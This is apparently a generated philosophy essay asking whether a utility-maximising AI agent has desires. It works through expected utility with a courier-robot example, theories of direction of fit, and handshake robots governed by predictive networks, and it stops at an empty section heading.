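# Whether a Utility-Maximising AI Agent Has Desires

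## Belief, desire and expected utility

People ordinarily explain an action by what the agent believed and wanted. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, explains a choice by probabilities, which measure how likely the agent takes various circumstances to be, and utilities, which measure how much the various results matter to the agent. The two explanations have the same structure, and many philosophers regard the second as a tidier version of the first. Artificial intelligence researchers often describe the systems they study in terms of probabilities and utilities. If utilities are desires under another name, then a machine that maximises expected utility wants things, much as a person wants a glass of water.

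A formula defines a utility maximiser, while a desire is a state of mind, so it is not obvious whether a utility maximiser has desires. Anything that reliably picks the option with the highest score under the formula is a utility maximiser, whatever else goes on inside it. Desires have effects beyond choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) describes Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel an urge for tea if she has to wait, enjoy the thought of it, find her mind going back to it, and judge that tea would be a good idea. Of these effects, the formula covers only making the tea. Philosophers disagree about which of them are part of the desire itself and which merely tend to come with it.

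### Acting for a reason

The modern account of belief-desire explanation dates from a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, reprinted as the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Suppose a man flips a switch and, when asked why, says he wanted to turn on the light. He does not mention his belief that the switch would do it, because anyone can infer that. Davidson called the desire and the belief together the "primary reason" for the action. It consists of a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind (here, turning on the light) and a belief that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include urges and cravings, but also moral principles, tastes and social conventions. Having one does not imply approval, since a man may long all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.

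The man doesn't know that the light also alerts a prowler outside. He has performed a single action, which can be described as "turning on the light" or "alerting the prowler", but his reason explains it only under the first description. So explaining an action by the agent's reason identifies what the agent intended to do, among all the things the agent brought about.

Davidson's main claim was that the primary reason for an action is also its cause. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. Either motive would make sense of the act, and the poisoner may be wrong about which one led to it. For Davidson, the real reason is the one that caused the action. Anyone who applies this account to machines therefore has to look for something in the machine that produces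 its behaviour, not just a description that fits that behaviour.

Davidson also denied that a desire is simply a disposition to act. Sugar is water-soluble if it dissolves when placed in water, and there is nothing more to being soluble than that. He thought desires have other criteria that are just as essential as action, such as their expression in feelings. If he was right, a record of a system's choices could not by itself define what the system wants.

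Most philosophers treat both beliefs and desires as propositional attitudes, meaning states directed at a proposition, or a way things might be. Someone can believe that the lift works and can also desire that it work. When people say that Nora wants tea, they name only a drink, but her desire is that she drink some tea soon. Owning a cup of tea that she never drank would not satisfy it, and drinking one ten years from now probably wouldn't either. Some philosophers resist this view, partly because animals seem to want things without grasping propositions. The usual reply is that an owl hunting a vole also has a desire that some states of affairs would satisfy and others would not.

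An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and an instrumental desire is a desire for a means to something else. A desire can be both, as a father may want his daughter to do well for her own sake and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instrumental desires have a fairly uncontroversial origin. Someone who wants one thing, and comes to think that a second thing would make it more likely, comes to want the second thing too. In a rational person, the new desire is stronger the more she wants the end and the more useful the means seems, which resembles multiplying the two.

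### Credence, utility and the courier robot

The switch-flipper had a single reason for acting. People usually have several, which favour different actions, and Davidson observed that a theory for predicting action would need some way to weigh desires and beliefs against one another. Expected utility theory provides one. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the theory's three basic notions through the choices of people who are unsure of their circumstances.

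A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. An agent who is certain that something is so has credence 1 in it, an agent who is certain that it is not so has credence 0, and one who is wholly undecided has credence 0.5. When a set of possible circumstances, or states, covers every case without overlap, the credences in them add up to 1. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that matter more to the agent. The gaps between the numbers carry information as well as their order, since they show how much better one outcome is than another. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an act A leads to outcome O₁ in state S₁, to O₂ in state S₂ and so on, then

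EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + Cr(S₂) × U(O₂) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ),

where Cr is the agent's credence and U its utility function. The theory's central principle is that a rational agent chooses an act with the greatest expected utility.

A robot that carries parcels to the upper floors of an office building can take the lift or the stairs, but it cannot check in advance whether the lift will get stuck. Its program assigns 10 to a fast delivery, 7 to a slow delivery by the stairs and 0 to being stuck in the lift.

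| | The lift works | The lift fails |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lift | fast delivery (10) | stuck in the lift (0) |
| Take the stairs | slow delivery (7) | slow delivery (7) |

Suppose the robot's credence that the lift works is 0.8. The lift then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The stairs lead to the same outcome whether or not the lift works, so their expected utility is 7, and the robot takes the lift. The word "expected" is slightly misleading, because any single attempt to use the lift yields either 10 or 0, never 8. If the robot's credence is 0.6, the lift's expected utility falls to 6, below the stairs' 7, and the robot takes the stairs. The two options tie at a credence of 0.7.

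The robot's credence that the lift is working might fall from 0.8 to 0.6 because its microphone picks up a grinding noise from the shaft. A working lift makes that noise on 30 per cent of occasions, and a faulty one on 80 per cent. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives a new credence of (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8), which is 0.24 / 0.40, or 0.6. The noise does not change the values 10, 7 and 0.

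Credence and utility look so much like belief and desire because the robot's credences change with the evidence, while its utilities stay fixed and determine which way it goes given that evidence. Philosophers call the corresponding difference between belief and desire a difference in direction of fit. Changing a utility can also change the robot's behaviour. If the credence stays at 0.6 but the value of a slow delivery drops from 7 to 5, the robot goes back to the lift, which now has the higher expected utility, at 6 against 5. In a person, we would describe the change in credence as learning something about the lift, and the change in utility as caring less about getting the parcel there by the stairs.

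Intrinsic and instrumental desires have counterparts too. The program assigns no value to riding in lifts as such. The lift's expected utility of 8 comes entirely from the value of a fast delivery and the chance of getting one, just as the strength of an instrumental desire depends on how much someone wants the end and how likely they think the means is to achieve it. Phillips-Brown (2021), in *What does decision theory have to do with wanting?*, makes the same point with two people who care only about the number of lives saved but disagree about whether a friend should give his pay to an anti-malaria charity. One thinks the charity is effective and wants him to donate. The other is sure it is a scam and doesn't want him to. They have the same ultimate values but different credences, so they want different things because the donation has a high expected value for one and a low expected value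 for the other.

### Why the resemblance leaves the question open

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the American philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how those facts settle what Karl believes and desires. Part of his answer was that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what his body does. In decision-theoretic terms, Karl's action at a given moment should have the greatest expected utility, given his beliefs and desires, of all the things he could do. Lewis thought that decision theory, used in this way, was not a specialist science but only a systematic statement of platitudes that everyone already accepts about belief, desire and choice. If so, an agent's utilities are its desires, with numbers representing their strength.

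But Lewis was discussing a person, Karl, and took his principles from the common-sense theory of persons. Karl has beliefs and desires if anybody does, and the problem is to say which ones. It is an open question whether the courier robot has any.

*Utility* is a technical term that matches *desire* only loosely, even for human beings. Someone who refuses a fourth slice of cake because she knows it would make her ill acts against a desire, in one ordinary sense of the word. But her utilities, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the term, include everything that motivates her, both the craving and the prudence. The textbook compares the term to *mass* and *force* in Newton's physics, which got their technical meaning from the laws in which they appear. On this approach, a utility is whatever plays the role the theory gives to utilities. It is then easy to grant that the robot has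 utilities, but unclear how much this tells us about whether it has desires.

Decision theorists disagree about whether utilities represent anything mental. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, distinguishes two readings. Suppose a woman drinks from the mug in front of her because she wants coffee and believes the mug contains some. On the mentalistic reading, assigning her a high utility for drinking coffee means ascribing to her a mental state that helps cause her to drink. On the behavioural reading, still common in economics, the assignment is a convenient description of a pattern in her choices and leaves open what goes on in her mind. Only on the mentalistic reading would "it maximises utility" be a claim about an AI agent's mind.

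Another question is what makes a number in the robot's program *about* deliveries. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* raises the general problem by asking what it would take to build an artificial agent that believes in extraterrestrial life. Making it produce the sounds "there is life on other planets" is neither necessary nor sufficient. Likewise, the 10 must be connected to fast delivery by how it interacts with the robot's sensors, other states and movements, not by its label. An engineer could rename the entry "world peace" without changing any of the robot's journeys. Philosophers differ on how much of that interaction is enough.

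### Three kinds of utility maximiser

AI researchers routinely identify goals with utilities. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents one standard model in which an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and chooses whatever maximises expected utility, with its goals in the utility function. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also takes the utility function to describe an agent's final goals, and adds that a system whose function gives every outcome the same value has, in effect, no final goals. The classical account of a rational agent, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) summarises it, requires only that the agent act *as though* it had beliefs and preferences and maximised utility. Systems can come to fit that description in very different ways.

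Engineers can write the utility function into the code, as in the courier robot. Its memory holds a table with the entries 10, 7 and 0, and a procedure reads the table, weights the entries by the current credences and sends the option with the highest expected utility to the motors. An engineer can find the numbers, change one and watch the robot take a different route, so the numbers clearly help to cause what it does. The question is whether stored values and a procedure that acts on them amount to a desire.

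The engineers could instead leave out the table and train the robot by reward. In reinforcement learning, which Levine describes as the dominant technique for training AI agents, a reward function gives the system a numerical score, and training adjusts the system so that its behaviour earns higher scores. A courier robot might receive 10 points for each fast delivery, 7 for each slow one and none for getting stuck in a stalled lift. After training, it might choose between lift and stairs exactly as the programmed robot does, without containing a table of values. The points were part of the training process, and Levine cautions that a system trained to maximise a reward often does not pursue that reward in use, particularly where conditions differ from those in training. For such a system, the question is whether the reward, or anything that training has left in the machine, plays the role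 of a desire.

In other cases nobody has built a utility function into the agent, but an observer finds that one fits its choices. Theorems guarantee that if an agent's choices are consistent enough, it behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. As Thoma notes, researchers have applied decision theory to rats and pigeons, and on the behavioural reading they can do so without a theory of what happens in the animals' heads. Large language models are a recent example. Their choices between pairs of outcomes fit a coherent utility ranking, although *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that the prospect of a "preferred" outcome does not reliably improve their work. A function inferred from behaviour also need not be the only one that fits. An observer who sees the courier switch to the stairs cannot tell from that alone whether its credence in the lift has fallen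 or its value for a slow delivery has risen. The question in these cases is whether fitting a utility function is enough for having desires, or whether the function is only the observer's summary of what the system does.

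## What direction of fit means

New evidence changed the courier robot's credences but not its utilities. Philosophers usually explain the corresponding difference between belief and desire with a story from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists match. Suppose the man has "butter" on his list but comes home with margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective has written "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective corrects it by changing his list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

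In the standard terms, which John Searle did most to popularise, a belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit, like the detective's record. If the belief and the world don't match, the belief should change. A desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit, like the shopper's list, so a mismatch calls for changing the world. Anscombe did not put it this way. She was writing about intentions and orders, not desires, and Frost (2012) argues in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* that she was comparing a judgement with a performance, either of which can be mistaken, rather than two kinds of mental state. The difference matters because a person can want something without setting out to do anything about it, in which case there is no performance that could be mistaken.

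The extension to desire owes much to Mark Platts's *Ways of Meaning* (1979). In Platts's formulation, beliefs aim at truth, and people should discard false ones. Desires aim at realisation, and a desire is not at fault merely because the world doesn't match it. Instead, the world, "crudely", should change to fit the desire. The word "crudely" is needed because, as Frost points out, there is no moral sense in which the world should change to fit someone's desire to commit murder out of curiosity. Platts also doubted that any desire was purely world-to-mind, because he suspected that all desires involve some belief.

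Archer's *Reconceiving Direction of Fit* raises a problem about belief. Someone who assumes something for the sake of argument, or fantasises about it, represents it as being so, as a believer does, but doesn't need to give up the assumption or fantasy because it is false. Archer concludes that the duty to revise a belief comes from belief's particular aim, truth, and that direction of fit is about inference. If I believe that the office door is shut, and that Professor Smith is away whenever it is shut, I can infer that she is away. Merely wanting the door shut doesn't entitle me to infer anything about her. Most other writers have kept the idea of a mismatch and tried to say more literally what "calls for changing" means.

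### Smith's dispositional account

The philosopher Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), tried to define direction of fit without words like "should". According to Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Smith wanted to use belief and desire to explain judgements about what people ought to do, so using "ought" to define them would have made the explanation circular. He used dispositions instead. A belief that p tends to disappear when the subject has a perception with the content that not-p. A desire that p tends to survive that perception, and disposes the subject to bring it about that p. If Nora believes that there is tea in the pot, then lifts the lid and sees that it's empty, she stops believing it. If she wants there to be tea in the pot, she still wants it after seeing that the pot is empty, and is disposed to make some.

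In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) argue that Smith's use of "perception" makes his account circular. Smith is trying to explain what beliefs and desires are, so he cannot assume either notion. Facts alone do not remove a false belief, which can last a lifetime if nobody corrects it. The account therefore needs another mental state, one that is not itself a belief, to make the subject aware of the contrary fact. But we would not say that someone perceives that the road is wet unless she believed that it was.

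Smith's phrase "a perception with the content that not p" avoids this difficulty, because a person can have such a perception and take it for an illusion. Sobel and Copp reply that the account then gives the wrong results. An experienced driver on a hot day sees what look like puddles ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A functionalist, who defines mental states by their causes and effects, might insist that the driver must have some slight tendency to stop believing this, because otherwise nothing would make the appearance an appearance *of* water. Sobel and Copp deny that the driver has any such tendency.

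They also consider two repairs. Smith might require that the subject treat the perception as evidence against p. But to treat something as evidence against p is to believe that it counts against p, so the account again relies on the notion of belief. Or he might leave the further state unspecified and require only that it have the content that not-p. That could work if beliefs and desires were the only states, since a belief that p gives way to a belief that not-p, whereas people often live with conflicting desires. But other states provide counterexamples. A new desire not to visit Paris tends to drive out an intention to visit it, so the test would wrongly class the intention as a belief. And someone who becomes content never to have seen Paris tends to lose the desire to see it.

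Stubborn beliefs are a problem for this account even if "perception" is clear enough. Sobel and Copp describe Fred, who is sure it won't rain. He sees black clouds approaching and admits that it looks like rain, but he remains sure. Nicole grants that the existence of evil makes it appear that there is no God, but still believes in God. Jim will not let any appearance shake his conviction that 2 + 2 = 4. It would be strange to conclude that Fred and Nicole merely wish for what they say they believe, or that Jim has no belief about the sum. Law adds the delusions that psychiatrists have documented, which resist correction.

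Some desires, by contrast, fade as soon as the person sees that the world doesn't match them. Sobel and Copp's Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers until they start losing, then moves to another team. While she supports them she wants them to win, even though seeing them lose would end the desire. Law cites the economist Amartya Sen's finding that Indian women typically rated their own health as better than men rated theirs, though it was no better by outside measures. Sen suggested that the women were content with less because they knew they had less access to health care. In Frost's simpler example, my desire that the car be red *now* tends to disappear when I see that it's blue, because I realise I can't have what I want.

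Defenders of Smith can point to the word "tends". Sugar is soluble even if it fails to dissolve in water already saturated with sugar, and perhaps Fred's belief is likewise disposed to yield, but something is blocking the disposition. Law sets out this reply but thinks that visual illusions defeat it. A lecturer uses a metre-stick to draw two lines of equal length, then adds the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which make one line look longer. The lecturer still believes that the lines are equal, and Law sees no reason to think this belief has any tendency to disappear. A defender could answer that the measurement blocks the tendency, but it does so only because the lecturer *believes* the measurement and distrusts the appearance. The account therefore again relies on the notion of belief, which it was meant to explain.

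Smith also suggested looking at betting to deal with awkward desires. A person who wants p should be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery with p as the prize. Sobel and Copp answer that some things cannot be prizes. For example, Sue wants the 49ers to win a real contest, and an official who simply awarded them the win would not give her what she wants.

The best reply is to give up the single test. In his notes, Smith says that by direction of fit he means the whole packages of dispositions that make up believing and desiring. Sobel and Copp themselves allow that a richer functionalist theory of this kind may be true, in which beliefs and desires differ in many ways, including the inferences they support. This seems right, and it accounts for the case of Fred, who uses his belief about the weather to decide whether to take an umbrella. But it also makes direction of fit a loose label for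 a bundle of differences. Frost observes that there could be any number of such bundles, so there is no longer a reason to expect exactly two.

### The normative account

On the normative account, direction of fit concerns which side *should* change when a mental state and the world don't match. A belief ought to change to fit the facts, whether or not it will, so Fred's stubbornness is less of a problem. Law notes that most of the counterexamples to Smith involve beliefs or desires that are defective in some way, and a norm can still apply to states that violate it. In the Müller-Lyer case, however, the lecturer ought to keep the belief, so the norm can be at most that people should give up beliefs that conflict with perceptions they have no independent reason to doubt.

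*Changing direction on direction of fit* (Gregory, 2012) gives a more exact version, on which beliefs and desires differ in their normative relations. *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* (Paar, 2025) quotes Gregory's definition of desire and applies it to the theory of value. On this definition, a state is a desire that P if, supposing P is not the case, the state gives its subject a "subjective reason" to make P the case. A subjective reason is roughly a reason from the subject's own point of view. This improves on the formulation that Platts qualifies with "crudely", because a reason can be outweighed. The would-be murderer may have a subjective reason to kill even though it is not true that the world should accommodate him. Sue's desire also meets the definition, since it gives her a reason to cheer for as long as it lasts.

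Sobel and Copp agree that different norms apply to beliefs and desires but deny that the norms make them what they are. If the norms relate these states directly to the world, the idea must be that a belief that p is proper only if p is true, whereas a desire that p can be proper when p is false. But a desire also has a satisfaction condition, which the world may or may not meet. Anyone who says that beliefs are assessed for truth and desires only for satisfaction is assuming the distinction that direction of fit was supposed to explain.

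The norm might instead relate the state to other mental states. Nick Zangwill proposed in 1998 that a perceptual experience that p makes a belief that p rational, while a desire that p makes it rational to intend to bring p about. Sobel and Copp reply that Zangwill has to explain what a perceptual experience is without presupposing belief, and so faces the same problem as Smith.

Their remaining objection is about the order of explanation. Murder is wrong because of other facts about the killing, and they argue that beliefs, similarly, ought to track the world because of something about beliefs that we can describe without an "ought". Zangwill would not accept this, since he holds that belief and desire each have a rational essence. The objection therefore doesn't refute him, but it raises a problem for anyone who wants to apply the account to an unfamiliar creature. We can't tell whether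 the creature's states are subject to the norms of belief or of desire until we know what makes a state subject to them.

### Humberstone's background intentions

Lloyd Humberstone, in a 1992 paper called *Direction of fit*, looked for the source of the norms in the subject's own mind. He thought that believing and wanting each involve an intention in the background about the belief or the want itself. Frost gives his two formulas:

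- mind-to-world: Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)
- world-to-mind: Intend(p / Wp)

Here B stands for believing, W for wanting, ¬ for "not", and the stroke for "given that". A believer intends not to believe p, given that p is false. Someone who wants p intends that p come about, given that she wants it. On this account, Nicole's faith is a belief because she intends not to believe falsehoods, even if she hasn't noticed that she believes one. Sue's support for the 49ers is a desire if she intends that they win while she wants them to, though "intends" sounds too strong for a spectator.

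Humberstone's account is also too strong for people at odds with their own desires. A man who hates his craving for cigarettes may have no intention to smoke, but he still has the craving. Humberstone accepted that "intention" was the wrong word in such cases but didn't supply the right one. Frost's more serious objection is that the account is circular. Intentions themselves have a world-to-mind direction of fit, so they can't be used to explain what that direction is. Gregory also argues that a version of the standard objection to Smith applies to Humberstone.

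### Millikan's functional account

The philosopher Ruth Millikan's account relies on the past rather than on present dispositions or intentions. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) uses the notion of a proper function, which is roughly what things of a certain type have done that explains why there continue to be more of them. Something can have a proper function that it seldom performs. The eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps grit out of the eye, but that is still its function, because those few successes explain why animals have the reflex.

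New states can have functions too. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before, and the pattern's function is still to hide the animal, because that is what the colour-changing mechanism is for. Similarly, Millikan says, a desire to climb Mount Everest backward gets its function from the mechanisms that form and use desires.

A representation is *directive*, in her terms, if it has the proper function of guiding the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about what it represents. Desires are directive. A representation is *descriptive* if the mechanisms that use it can do their own jobs in the way they were designed to only if it is true. My belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet helps me to stay dry, in the normal way, only if the umbrella is there. The two definitions are therefore not simply mirror images of each other.

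Stubborn beliefs and fickle desires are not much of a problem for this account. Nicole's belief can be descriptive however she responds to evidence, because the definition concerns what would have to be true for the belief to guide her successfully. Sue's desire can likewise be directive however soon it fades. The account is also compatible with most desires going unsatisfied. Millikan grants that this may be true, and that some desires, such as the desire to square the circle, could never be satisfied.

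### Wishes about the past and desires already satisfied

Nobody can do anything about the past, but people often want it to have been different. Archer (2013), in *The Rational Significance of Desire*, sets aside what the philosopher Tony Milligan calls "helpless desires", such as the desire to alter the past or to fly like a bird, and studies desires that dispose people to act instead. Smith can't set helpless desires aside if his account is to cover all desires. Lauria (2017), in *The 'Guise of the Ought-to-Be'*, describes the usual defence, which is that someone who wants to change the past would try to if he believed he could. Others say these are wishes rather than desires.

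The defence is plausible, but it makes the disposition very remote from anything the person will ever do. Gregory's definition has a similar difficulty, since it is hard to see how regret about last year could give anyone a reason to make last year different. Humberstone's has a greater one, because people don't ordinarily intend what they know to be impossible. Millikan can treat the wish as she treats the desire to square the circle. The system that produces desires has the function of getting them fulfilled, even though it can't fulfil this one.

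Philosophers disagree about whether someone can still desire what they believe they already have. Lauria imagines Sam, who has always wanted to see Niagara Falls, standing in front of them and saying that he wants to see Niagara Falls. He could sensibly want to *go on* seeing them, but that is a different desire. Many philosophers since Plato have concluded that a desire ends once the person who has it believes it is satisfied, a principle known as the "death of desire". Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their *Introduction* to a collection on desire, call it a dogma and name philosophers who reject it.

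None of these accounts settles whether a desire persists once it is satisfied. Smith describes what happens when the subject perceives that not-p, but leaves open what happens when she perceives that p. Gregory defines the state by the reason it would give if P were false, and that could still be true of Sam at the railing. Millikan's theory suggests that a satisfied desire has no further function to perform, but the desire may persist anyway.

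Lauria uses another case against the common view that an unsatisfied desire requires *the subject* to act. Romeo wants to see Juliet and could arrange it by letter, but before he writes, he runs into her in Venice by chance. If his desire required him to bring the meeting about, he would have failed to do something he should have done. But he got exactly what he wanted. Lauria concludes that desire requires only that the world come to match it, however that happens, and that it is intention that requires the subject to act.

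His own test compares the conditions that satisfy a state with the conditions that make it correct. These are the same for a belief, which is both satisfied and correct when it is true. They can differ for a desire, because a vicious person may get what he wants and a virtuous one may not. The test works well for Romeo, but it depends on the assumption that desires can be correct or incorrect, which anyone who thinks of desires as brute urges will deny.

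### States that face both ways

In the 1995 paper, Millikan mainly argued that some representations have both directions at once. She named them "pushmi-pullyu" representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. The call is directive because its function is to bring the chicks to the food. It is also descriptive because it can do this only if there is food where the hen is calling. Millikan thinks the call probably produces a chick's movement directly, without the chick first forming a belief that there is food there, consulting its desire to eat and working out what to do. Similarly, a honeybee's dance shows other bees both where the nectar is and where to fly.

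Millikan argues that such a state is simpler than a belief or a desire, not a combination of the two. A purely factual representation is useless to an animal unless the animal also represents goals and can combine the two by inference, and a pure representation of a goal is useless without facts. Beliefs and desires would therefore have evolved later, as specialised versions of a state that represented facts and goals at once.

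Millikan suspects that people still have pushmi-pullyu states, which both describe and direct, where these work well enough. An intention guides what a person does and also describes their future, so that they can plan other things around it. It would be wasteful for a brain to store the same information twice, once for each purpose. A parent who tells a child "we don't eat peas with our fingers" likewise both describes a custom and enforces it.

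*Against representations with two directions of fit* (2014) argues that nothing could have both directions. If such a representation did not match the world, both would have to change, which would produce a new mismatch, and so on forever. Suppose the shopper's list says "butter" but he comes home with margarine. If he changes the list to "margarine" while his wife exchanges the margarine for butter, the list and the shopping still don't match. The argument does not seem to apply to the hen's call, because its two contents, "here's food now" and "come here now and eat", are different. If there is no food, the hen has made a mistake, and if the chicks stay away, the fault is in their response. Intentions are a harder case, because Millikan says that their descriptive and directive contents are the same. She could answer that an intention makes its own description true by producing the action,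 so only the world has to change.

Another objection comes from Artiga, who argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu states, then theories like Millikan's imply that all representations are. If he is right, the functional account does not separate belief from desire.

Whether one state can have both directions of fit also bears on the Humean theory of motivation, the view that a belief never moves anyone to act without a separate desire. A common argument for the theory, which Law sets out, is that states that represent facts have the mind-to-world direction, states that motivate have the world-to-mind direction, and no single state can have both, so no belief-like state can motivate. Law accepts a normative version of the distinction but thinks the argument fails. On this version, beliefs are subject to norms of evidence,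 and desires are subject to norms of prudence and morality. These are different kinds of "ought", so they can conflict over the same state without contradiction. Suppose someone offers me a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and I manage it. I ought to give up the belief because the evidence is against it, but I also ought to keep it because of the money.

This shows that two kinds of norm can govern one state, but it doesn't quite show that one state can have both directions of fit. The money gives me a reason to keep my belief, but no reason to get any pixies marching, so Law's example is a belief with a reward attached and doesn't also work as a desire. The Humean still has to explain why no state can have both directions of fit, and the two kinds of norm make that hard. In *Refitting the Mirrors*, Miracchi and Carter go further and argue that many attitudes and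 purposeful activities answer to norms in both directions.

Smith's dispositional version leaves a similar gap. Frost points out that it involves three dispositions: to disappear on a contrary perception, to persist through one, and to move the subject to act. The first two exclude each other, but the account allows a state to move its subject to act and also disappear when perception contradicts it. Philosophers call this hypothetical state a "besire". So even if direction of fit correctly describes two roles, it doesn't follow that two states must fill them.

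### What the accounts require of a system

All four accounts presuppose that a system's states are about something, since otherwise there is nothing for the world to match, but they differ greatly in what else they require. Smith's account requires two kinds of internal state. Given the same contrary input, one kind gives way, while the other persists and leads the system to change whatever the input was about. It does not matter what the system is made of, and an investigator could test for the difference by supplying contrary input and observing the response. If the whole package of dispositions counts, the investigator must also decide how much of it is enough.

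The normative account requires a system that can have reasons. An experiment could show that one of the system's states regularly leads it to bring p about, but showing that the state gives it a *reason* to do so would take further argument. Humberstone's account is the most demanding because the system must have intentions about its own beliefs and wants, which would probably exclude hens and human infants. This requirement also makes the account a poor guide in doubtful cases, since anyone unsure whether a system has desires will be at least as unsure whether it has intentions about them.

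Millikan's account requires that the mechanisms that produce and use a system's states exist because earlier states of that kind guided behaviour successfully. An exact copy of a person that came together by chance this morning would therefore have no desires yet. The history need not be biological, since Millikan also ascribes proper functions to words and grammatical forms, which speakers keep using because of their effects on hearers. Some directive representations, such as orders and the hen's call, are not desires. A desire, for Millikan, represents a goal separately from any fact, so an animal can have the goal before it knows how to reach it and must infer from its beliefs how to act on it.

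## Whether direction of fit applies to machines

### The courier robot's table

By Smith's test, the courier robot seems to have both beliefs and desires. It lowers its credence that the lift is working when it detects a grinding noise. The utility of 10 it assigns to a fast delivery stays the same even after a trip that leaves it stuck, and continues to steer it towards fast deliveries.

But the utility survives only because nobody wrote code to change it, and the same is true of many other numbers in the program. Suppose the robot measures distance by counting the turns of its wheels, and the code gives their circumference as 0.50 metres. To reach an office 20 metres away, the robot rolls 40 turns. After a year the wheels have worn down to 0.48 metres, so it stops after 19.2 metres, 80 centimetres short of the door. The camera detects the gap every day, but the program never changes the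 0.50. If surviving contrary evidence were enough to make something a desire, the robot would desire that its wheels have a circumference of 0.50 metres.

The wheel figure fails the other half of Smith's test, since it never leads the robot to do anything about its wheels. It is an out-of-date record, and the mistake is in the number. Both numbers affect where the robot goes, but one way to tell them apart without relying on their labels is to change each one and see whether the robot then does worse by its own table. If an engineer changes the circumference to 0.60, the robot stops even further from the door and makes fewer fast deliveries. If she changes the value of a fast delivery from 10 to 5, the robot takes the stairs on every trip. She may regard that change as a blunder, but taking the stairs is the best the robot can do by the new table.

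Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, give two conditions that capture this difference. A desire-like state serves as a benchmark when the agent chooses between courses of action. It is also independent of the agent's beliefs about its environment, so any changes to it follow different rules from changes to those beliefs. The wheel figure is independent in this way but isn't a benchmark. The utilities meet both conditions, so they are more than fixed parameters. They don't have to be fixed, either. An engineer could make the value of a fast delivery drop whenever someone complains about speeding in the corridors, and the robot would still use that value to choose between actions.

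Whether that makes the utilities desires depends on how much a desire involves. Junker and colleagues think a state with these two features is a desire, but their notion of desire is deliberately thin and leaves open which theory of desire is right. On that notion, three numbers and a rule for comparing options are enough for a desire. The other accounts of direction of fit give different answers. Millikan's could count the table as directive if engineers keep copying it because it gets parcels delivered. Humberstone's excludes the robot because it has no intentions about its credences, and on Gregory's, the answer depends on whether a number in a table can give a robot a reason. Anyone who finds it absurd that the courier wants things can accept that its utilities have the right direction of fit and conclude that desire requires more.

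### A robot that yields by degrees

The courier stores its credences and utilities separately. A handshaking robot could instead have a single expectation of how a handshake goes, and a number that sets how far this expectation shifts towards what the other person's hand is doing. At a low setting, the expectation stays fixed and the robot grips firmly and forcefully, so the expectation behaves like a desire. At a high setting, the same expectation shifts completely to match the other person's hand and the handshake is limp, so it behaves like a belief.

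Sawada, Ohata and Tani (2023), in *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle*, experimented with a robot much like this. A neural network in their humanoid, Torobo, predicts the robot's next joint angles, and the motors use the prediction as a target. The researchers trained the network on four repeating arm movements and on the odds of passing from one to another. An experimenter then held the robot's arms and tried to push it from one movement into the next. A setting called the meta-prior determined how closely the network kept to what it had learned, and higher values made the robot firmer. The experimenter needed little force at a setting of 0.01 and significantly more at 0.1. Above 0.1, he had difficulty starting a change of movement at all. The force needed also depended on what the robot expected. With the setting kept at 0.01, changes that the robot had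 not learned took more force than familiar ones, and 6 of 30 attempts failed.

In a later version, described in *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing* (Oyama, Sawada and Tani, 2026), the robot changes the setting itself. Its software keeps a running average of how badly the network has accounted for recent joint movements. If the mismatch stays high, the robot tends to switch to a yielding setting, and when the mismatch has died down, it tends to switch back to the firm one. In one task, a person guided the arms steadily through a single learned movement. Excess torque, a measure of how hard the robot and the person were working against each other, averaged 6.86 newton-metres in the firm setting and 3.57 in the yielding one. The researchers fixed the two settings and the switching rule beforehand, but they regard the settings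 as two regions of a continuum.

These robots are good evidence that direction of fit depends on how a system uses a state, since the network's learned parameters stay the same while the setting changes. They are weaker evidence that direction of fit comes in degrees. Resistance to contrary perception certainly does, but on Smith's account a desire also moves the agent to act. The meta-prior controls just the resistance. In Torobo the two go together only because the network's prediction always goes to the motors. If someone disconnected the motors and turned the meta-prior up, the network would go on expecting its arms to swing while they hung still, which would be closer to a delusion than to a desire.

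Torobo also has more than one relevant state. Its controller subtracts the measured angle of each joint from the predicted angle and pushes in proportion to the difference. The measurement records where the arm is, and the prediction sets where it should go. A robot with an accurate belief about its arm and a separate, weak desire to keep its own rhythm would yield much the same way, so a soft handshake is poor evidence for a state halfway between belief and desire.

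### Active inference

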